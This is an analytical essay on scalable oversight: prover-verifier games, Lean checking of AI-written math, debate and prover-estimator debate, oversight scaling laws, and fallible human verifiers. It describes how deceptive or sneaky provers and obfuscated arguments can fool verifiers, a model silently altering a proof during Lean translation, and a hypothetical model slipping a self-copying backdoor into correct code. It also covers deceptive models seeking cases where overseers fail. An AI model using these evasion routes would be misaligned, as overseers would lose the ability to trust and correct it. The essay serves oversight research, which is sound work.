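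In 2024, Amit and colleagues introduced Self-Proving Models, which learn to convince a fixed verifier of this kind. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the verifier must not accept a false answer from any possible prover, whereas the model only has to convince the verifier on most problems of the kind the model will face. If the model fails, the user gets no certified answer rather than a false one. The verifier also keeps checking answers after training, unlike the one in OpenAI's game.

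Finding a suitable check is difficult. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The schedule has to satisfy 50 requirements, and the organizer checks one at random against the records. A schedule with a single conflict would fail this check 2 percent of the time and would still have a 13 percent chance of passing 100 such checks. The organizer can calculate this risk only because someone has listed the requirements and the records are accurate. The verifier's designer supplies the standard of correctness once, in advance, and after that the verifier doesn't need an answer key. Nobody knows how to write such a list of requirements for an essay or a medical plan.

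Fixed checking goes furthest in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, which a program can check step by step. An author can mark a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", so a finished proof contains none. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced solutions to ten longstanding problems in August 2026, it released Lean proofs of all ten with no "sorry" in them.

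### What Lean settled about 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next large release was much less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. About 42 percent of the main results have one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

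A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, but Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

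Lean is meant to catch mistakes like the one that forced OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical studies. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports the mathematician Alex Townsend's argument that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. But people still have to judge several things even when a Lean proof is complete.

A proof checker such as Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. The theorem is now trivial, because any even number n is 1 plus the odd number n − 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and only a person who read the definition would notice that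 it did not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

Another question is whether the Lean proof supports the argument that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with an incorrect proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only the written proof and was told that Lean had verified it would have trusted a false argument.

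Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved the problem. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ between the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

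According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true and only the paper's proof is in doubt. The mismatch resembles the behavior of Kim and Lee's translator, which could keep a solver's answer while replacing its reasoning. It matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

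Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. Their theorem rules out a translator that is guaranteed to be faithful to every text, but one might still work on most actual papers, since mathematicians routinely resolve such ambiguities. The examples from OpenAI's proof are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

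A Lean proof also doesn't explain why a theorem is true or establish whether it is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it in the bin.

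When the same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". Without a Lean proof or an expert's verdict, we can't tell whether the model found an error or failed to follow the argument. During training, such a rejection would train the prover to explain more, but after publication someone has to check whether the rejection is right.

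Not all the texts were bad, and Infobae quotes another mathematician who thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better than before. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it says it will pay for workshops on understanding the results and plans better exposition in future releases. People edited a paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it readable. So OpenAI needed human work on legibility even with a perfect source of correctness labels. Training a prover only to satisfy Lean rewards readable writing no more than training it only to match an answer key.

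### Training without labels

For problems that have neither an answer key nor a formal checker, Kirchner and colleagues suggest using consistency and convincingness as signals. They did not test either as a substitute for labels.

The simplest use of consistency is to have a model answer the same question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60 percent of the time. The majority of five independent attempts will be right 68 percent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 32 percent of the time. Voting favors the answer the model is already most likely to give, so it raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions where a wrong answer is more likely. Without labels, it is hard to know which kind of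 question one has.

Unsupervised elicitation extends the idea from one question to many. It assumes that a model can already partly distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model. Labels that accept 3 × 42 = 126 in one solution and reject it in another would fit badly. But labels can be coherent without being true, because a set that marked every solution by what a typical textbook author would accept could fit together just as well, even where textbooks are wrong.

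Peer prediction uses several models and rewards each one if its answer helps predict the others' answers to the same question, beyond what their usual answers would predict. A model that always answers "correct" gets no reward, because its answer carries no information about the particular solution. If the models answer independently, the truth is the most obvious thing for their answers to have in common. But models that have all learned the same misconception can also get the reward by repeating it.

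Training models to be convincing has some experimental support. Kirchner and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024), who trained models only to be persuasive, with no correctness labels, and found that the models' arguments helped both people and weaker models judge answers to questions about a story. But those arguments consisted mainly of quotations from the story, which gave the judges reliable evidence because the set-up verified them. In OpenAI's experiment, where the judge had no verified quotations, rewarding the model only for the judge's score eventually produced wrong answers with high scores.

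In more recent simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model challenged another's answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. The answers that the challenger accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The challenger did reject most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the other model to defend. A developer who wanted to use acceptance as a label would first need labeled answers to check whether acceptance predicts accuracy for their particular pair of models.

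### When prover and verifier make the same mistakes

All these methods, along with DeepSeek's automated labelling, depend on one model detecting errors that another has missed. Goel and colleagues tested how much models' mistakes differ, using a measure called CAPA. It adjusts for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, because two accurate models often agree just by being right.

If two models are each right on 80 percent of a set of four-option questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 64 percent of the time and both will pick the same wrong option about 1.3 percent of the time, so they will agree by chance on about 65.3 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their score is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than models with unrelated mistakes would. The full version of the score also accounts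 for how confident each model is in each option.

In the judging experiment, nine models graded the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could have arisen because more accurate models both earn higher scores and are more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

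In one case, the judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and marked far too many of both models' answers as correct, although written and multiple-choice accuracy need not match exactly.

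In the experiment on imperfect labels, students also learned less from a weaker supervisor when its mistakes were similar to their own. Across tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. On examples that the supervisor got right but a student trained on true labels got wrong, a student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2 percent of the time, so a weaker supervisor can pass on some strengths that the student lacks.

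Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on two benchmarks, then measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models. If the trend continues, a jury of the best available models would offer less protection than its size suggests.

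These findings have limits that Goel and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. The models all date from early 2025 or before. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, where a model picks an answer without justifying it. A model that makes the same mistake as another when solving a problem might still detect the faulty step when reading the other's solution. If checking is easier than solving, agreement on answers will overstate how often a verifier misses errors. Goel and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that a verifier may also favour solutions in a style like its own.

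OpenAI's game offers a partial answer, since the sneaky prover searches for errors that the verifier misses. The game worked even though both models came from the GPT-4 family. But without an answer key, a sneaky prover that finds a shared blind spot is indistinguishable from a helpful one.

DeepSeek's prover and verifier are the same model, so on this argument their errors should overlap almost completely. The experts' marks suggest that the overlap did little harm on competition problems, where the verifier started with plenty of expert-scored proofs to learn from. These marks don't show what would happen after many more rounds of automated labelling, or in a field where experts had scored fewer examples.

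Developers could estimate the error rate of the automated labels at moderate cost by having experts check a random sample. If experts found no errors in 300 proofs labelled correct, the developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of such labels were wrong. The required sample does not grow with the dataset, so people could audit millions of labels this way. However, the experts would have to be able to judge the sampled proofs.

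## The argument for systems whose work people cannot check

Experts can audit a verifier's labels only while they can still judge the work being labelled. OpenAI's claim about autonomy extends to superintelligent systems, whose work may be beyond any expert. The announcement does not argue for this extension, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Checking a justified answer is easier than producing one.
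2. Developers can make a weaker verifier sound against a stronger prover.
3. People can check whatever text that verifier can check, or else a chain of verifiers connects the two.
4. A system whose answers are checkable is under enough control to count as aligned.

If all four premises hold, developers could align a system without anyone judging its work directly. Each premise is true in some cases, but it may not be true for systems whose work people cannot check.

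### Is checking easier than solving?

The first premise plainly holds for a puzzle such as a Sudoku, and larger tasks sometimes reduce to small checks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of debate, in which two models argue before a judge. One model writes a long change to a program. The other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value, and they argue until they disagree only about which version of a library the company's servers run. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

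This works only if the second model can find a fault to point to. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics, including evasiveness and exploiting ambiguous wording, but not for one they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion through many steps, a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

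Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors can split this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits that half again. Twenty rounds would divide the whole range into about a million parts, at most two of which contain a factor.

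The honest debater relies on a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, though they can't say where. Any step the judge examines in the honest proof will be right, but so will almost any step in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell these two apart, because finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They think the physics arguments were harder to distinguish, and describe how to construct such an argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten such claims have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true. The argument almost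 certainly has a flaw, but the debater knows no better than anyone else where it is.

A judge who refused to trust any long argument would also exclude honest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

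They conclude that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small compared with the computation available in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. For instance, an experienced radiologist may be justifiably 90 percent sure that a shadow on a scan is harmless, but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model that has learned from millions of scans would have the same problem to a greater degree.

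The first premise therefore holds for answers with a short or robust justification, but it is doubtful for much of what a very capable model might know. The problem did not arise in OpenAI's experiment, because the verifier could read every step of a grade-school solution and an answer key showed which solutions were wrong. Without the key, a long proof with one wrong step that nobody can find would look the same as a correct proof.

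### Can the weaker side win?

The 2024 experiment gives the second premise limited support. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute became harder to fool, but only on easy problems and against attacks of limited length. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the problems matters a great deal. One simulation paired Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67 percent of Sonnet's correct first answers without a change, and 15 percent of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right.

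Haiku was not trained against a deceptive prover, and each question was run only once. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, acceptance was still informative on the harder exam, where Gemini accepted 73 percent of correct answers and 37 percent of wrong ones. A better verifier can evidently help, but the argument depends on the verifier remaining weaker than the prover.

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to prove that a weaker or equal side can win even against obfuscated arguments. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, whereas in earlier versions of debate the opponent had to say which one was false. Alice then chooses a subclaim to break down further and bets on whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. At each stage, the program compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim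 with what his new estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his estimate with a person's judgment. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she bet in the right direction, and loses if she bet in the wrong one.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can express this by giving each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion, which depends on all ten, a 0 percent chance. Alice can pick a subclaim and bet that 90 percent is too low, but she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Nine of the ten are true, so she gains nothing on average, and Bob has refuted the argument without locating the flaw.

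However, Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose she presents a correct proof with 100 steps, and Bob claims that exactly one is wrong, giving each step a 99 percent chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, but she can win only 0.01 by challenging one, so Bob risks very little by denying a true conclusion.

Bob could not do this to every argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. With 90 studies, 60 are favourable, and Bob would have to claim that 15 of those are wrong to remove the majority. He would have to give each favourable study a 75 percent probability of being right, and Alice would win 0.25 by challenging any of them.

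The paper's term for the difference between these cases is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. For the drug studies, ρ is 4, and for the 100-step proof it is 100. A low ρ means that the conclusion isn't very sensitive to errors in any one part.

### What the proof assumes

The main theorem shows that Alice can win against any Bob if she can break a true claim into subclaims that she can answer herself and the breakdown is stable. It also shows that if she argues for false claims, some Bob with not much more computation than Alice can keep her average reward low, even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. Instability therefore limits how many true claims the method can establish but doesn't make it unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will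 reject some true claims for this reason. They suggest using a formal checker such as Lean for mathematical proofs, which depend on every step.

The theorem does answer Barnes and Christiano. It shows that Bob exists, but its proof doesn't provide a practical way to build him. The proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Developers would instead have to hope that ordinary training finds a good Bob. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

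A second theorem applies at an equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. It guarantees that Alice answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly if nearly all questions have arguments that are both stable and answerable. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, only about 2.4 questions per million can fail each condition, and training must come within an equally small margin of the equilibrium. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so weaker ones might be enough in practice. If Alice cannot find suitable arguments, her average reward falls below a known threshold, so the failure should be visible.

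The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong in some debates. The judge's answers in the final round count as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the remaining problems include systematic human errors and the chance that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it. The error occurred even though the original proof was short enough for experts to read in full and was written by people who specialize in hidden flaws.

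### How the odds change with the gap

Even a verifier that can beat a somewhat stronger prover may lose to a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and estimate how performance in each game depends on general ability. They give each player an Elo score, as in chess. A player's score in a given game stays flat while the player is too weak to play it, rises linearly with general ability, then levels off when further ability no longer helps.

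In the standard Elo formula, a player D points behind wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). An overseer 100 points behind would win 36 percent of the time, and one 400 points behind would win 9 percent. Because of the plateaus, the same difference in general ability can matter a lot in one task and very little in another. Checking a grade-school sum may be so easy that a far stronger prover is no better at deceiving the overseer, but that would be little evidence of how well an overseer could check a new drug or a large program.

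The usual proposal for large gaps is to cross them in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and they derive conditions under which it succeeds and the number of stages that gives it the best chance. The same idea appears in the third premise.

### A chain from the verifier to a person

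The third premise starts from the 2024 finding that training against a small verifier kept solutions legible to hurried contractors. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that making outputs verifiable by less capable models may help people incrementally when human feedback is scarce. But their method failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. If that limit applies at larger scales, stronger provers will need stronger verifiers, and eventually the verifier may follow arguments no person can. A prover with a billion times the compute of the smallest verifier would need two models in between, each with a thousand times the compute of the one before it.

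Such a chain can fail at any stage. Suppose five stages separate a person from the strongest model, each has a 95 percent chance of working, and failures at different stages are independent. The whole chain then works with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. For a 99 percent chance overall, each stage would need to work 99.8 percent of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. The chain would work 95 percent of the time if all the failures happened in the same cases, and 75 percent if they never overlapped. Models do tend to share mistakes, so the chain would look better than 77 percent on average, but nobody would notice the cases where every stage fails. More seriously, each verifier would probably learn from labels that the previous one approved, so one failure could make the next more likely. The 95 percent is also an average over cases, and a deceptive model could look for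 the cases in which its overseer fails.

Adding stages makes each gap smaller, which can offset the extra chances to fail. The table uses the standard Elo formula for a model whose general ability is 800 points above a person's. It assumes that checking gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at every stage and that the stages are independent. These numbers illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates by Engels and colleagues.

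| Stages | Gap at each stage | Chance that one stage works | Chance that all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four stages work best here, but they still fail two times out of three. If checking gave the overseer no advantage, one stage would work about 1 percent of the time and four stages about 0.3 percent. Adding stages can help only if checking already gives the overseer an advantage, as the first premise assumes.

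Developers could improve these odds by giving the overseer several attempts, better tools or access to the model's internals. They could also test each stage against deliberately deceptive models before trusting it. These tests are most informative at the bottom of the chain, where people can tell whether the overseer was right.

### When the verifier is a fallible person

A person has to carry out the final checks, and people make mistakes even when they know what to do. The theory of debate usually treats human judgments as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a verifier who may carry out a check wrongly, and calculate how such errors affect soundness and completeness.

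In their protocol, a person questions a model about a fixed claim. The person rejects the claim if it fails a check. Passing a check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, no matter what the model said. Questions that only clarify the argument can guide the person but don't count as evidence. The person accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if time runs out first.

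Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time when done correctly, and the person does it correctly 90 percent of the time. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check done incorrectly, so its chance of passing a given check is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 if the person made no mistakes. The table shows how many passed checks the person needs to keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below 5 percent. It assumes that the model always answers adequately when the claim is true.

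| Checks executed correctly | Passed checks needed | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | At least 95% |
| 90% | 6 | At least 53% |
| 80% | 6 | At least 26% |

If the designer knows how often people err, the protocol can stay sound. The main harm is then that true claims get rejected, since each further check gives a person another chance to make that mistake. But if the designer assumes perfect checking and people are right only 80 percent of the time, a false claim could survive five checks 7.8 percent of the time instead of 3.1 percent.

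Splitting a long check into small ones can help, because people may be more reliable on each. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a matrix multiplication, where the aim is to accept false claims at most 5 percent of the time and true claims at least 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact test, but under their assumptions a person does it correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so they could accept false claims up to 6.2 percent of the time. With five small random checks, the person accepts false claims at most 3.3 percent of the time and true claims at least 91.1 percent of the time. Four checks would miss the first target, and six would miss the second. The advantage depends on invented figures for mental effort. If the full multiplication is assumed to be half as difficult, it also meets both targets.

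For some tasks, no number of checks is workable. In the earlier example of the conference schedule, an organizer who has 100 requirements and performs each check with 90 percent reliability would need 332 passed random checks to bring the chance of accepting a flawed schedule below 5 percent, but the chance of performing them all correctly is practically zero. Checking each requirement once would be far more sensible, but that takes a complete list of requirements, which people lack when they cannot understand the work.

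In this model, legibility matters because a clearer text should make a person more likely to carry out each check correctly. The guarantee needs a minimum level of reliability that holds after any exchange, including one in which the AI model answers truthfully but arranges the evidence so that it is hard to check. An average from a human study is therefore not enough, and the 2024 experiment with contractors provides only an average, on text that no one had designed to confuse them. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their protocol with people, and they say it is still unknown whether people can perform such checks reliably.

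### Correct answers and acceptable goals

The fourth premise is that checkable answers lead to an aligned system. Barnes and Christiano make the best case for it in an appendix. They are concerned with harm that a model causes knowingly, not through incompetence. A model that recommends a dangerous plan for its hidden benefits must know what the plan would do. If developers could get the model to report everything it knew, a supervisor would also foresee the danger and could train the model not to make such plans. Checkable answers would then protect people from the model's hidden goals even if no one could identify those goals.

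A verifier checks only answers to questions that someone asks. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts customer records. Thousands of different programs would sort them correctly, and the model could always choose one that lets another copy of itself into the company's system. Everything it claimed about the sorting would still be true. The verifier could reject such a program if the developer made security a requirement, but the developer would have to think of that first. Getting a model to volunteer information that nobody asked for is a separate problem, and Zhang and colleagues say that their protocol does not elicit such hidden knowledge or solve alignment.

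They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, such as "This model will never deceive its users." No collection of correct answers proves that claim, because the model might behave differently on the next question. A developer could instead check every action as the model takes it, which would turn alignment into a long series of smaller claims. This would be much better than a single test before release, but the verifier would have to keep working after training, whereas OpenAI's verifier only has to supply a training reward.

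Even perfect knowledge of a plan's consequences would not show whether the plan is acceptable. Suppose a health service can fund one of two treatments. The first would save ten people who would each live another 8 years, and the second would save six who would each live another 50. A verifier can confirm that the first saves more lives and the second more years of life, 300 against 80. Deciding which is better also requires a judgment about how much weight to give lives saved and years gained.

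Somebody has to supply that standard, whether a legislature, the health service, the patients or the company that trained the model, and they may well disagree. Kirchner and colleagues hope to extend their method to data on human preferences, but the labels in such data are themselves human judgments. The verifier would save people from rating the clarity of each justification, but their opinions would still determine which answers count as correct.

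The developer could write down general principles and have a model apply them to particular cases, which would reduce the number of human judgments, perhaps by a great deal. But when two principles conflict, or a case arises that the developer did not anticipate, the model's verdict is an extrapolation from what people have said so far. The most direct way to find out whether they would endorse it is still to ask them. That is difficult if they cannot understand the case, so the argument again depends on the third premise.

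### Preparing work for people or replacing their judgment

"Autonomy" in OpenAI's claim could mean that a verifier helps train a model to write work people can check, or that the verifier's approval replaces human judgment. If a model calculates drug doses, the first kind of verifier helps it set out the calculation for a pharmacist to check, while the second approves the dose for release without a pharmacist checking it.

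OpenAI's announcement describes the goal as aligning systems "without direct human oversight", which suggests replacing human judgments. But the word "direct" could still allow people to choose the labels and audit the results. The paper supports this more modest reading, since Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility to humans as the eventual aim.

The two readings depend on different premises. If verifiers only prepare the work, people must be able to check the result, so the third premise is essential. The fourth matters less, because people can still reject a correct answer that serves an unacceptable goal. If verifiers replace people, the final text doesn't need to be legible to anyone. Soundness then has to hold without people to catch errors, and the claim that the system is aligned depends entirely on the fourth premise.

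OpenAI's human study is therefore an odd fit for its remark about superintelligence. The study's main finding, that people could still judge the prover's solutions, is evidence for verifiers that prepare work for people to judge, but it is largely irrelevant to a system that people no longer judge. Only the results on the verifier's robustness bear on replacing human judgment, and they come from easy problems with an answer key.

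Replacing human judgments would be hardest to justify in alignment research, where AI systems would study how to make their successors safe and other AI systems would evaluate the findings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) has automated researchers work on ten known failures whose severity can be measured with benchmarks or automated auditing tools. It compares them to 28 people with at least a year's experience of technical safety research and a paper on the failure in question.

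For those ten failures, a score serves almost as an answer key because it shows whether the behaviour has improved. The August paper warns that such scores are only proxies for how a model will behave in use, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A model could therefore pass every automated audit and still be unsafe in a way the audits don't cover.

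*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) concerns the open-ended work, in which researchers have to decide, for instance, what a result on a proxy implies about real alignment, or how much confidence to draw from many pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses. According to the paper, errors in automated research of this kind will probably be harder to identify than errors in human research. Developers could train agents for this work on easier tasks and hope that the skill generalizes, or break hard tasks into parts that people can evaluate, but the paper identifies unresolved problems with both approaches. Developers also can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, which often give themselves away by stating their intentions or taking obviously deceptive actions.

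The May paper points to two kinds of task that could help. Some tasks are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a non-expert, so a non-expert can stand in for the overwhelmed supervisor while the expert scores the test. Others come from research finished after a model's training data ends, so people know the result but the model does not. Both would test verifiers on much more realistic work than grade-school maths. But scoring the test requires someone who can already judge the work, so using the results to justify replacing people on harder work would still rely on the results generalizing.
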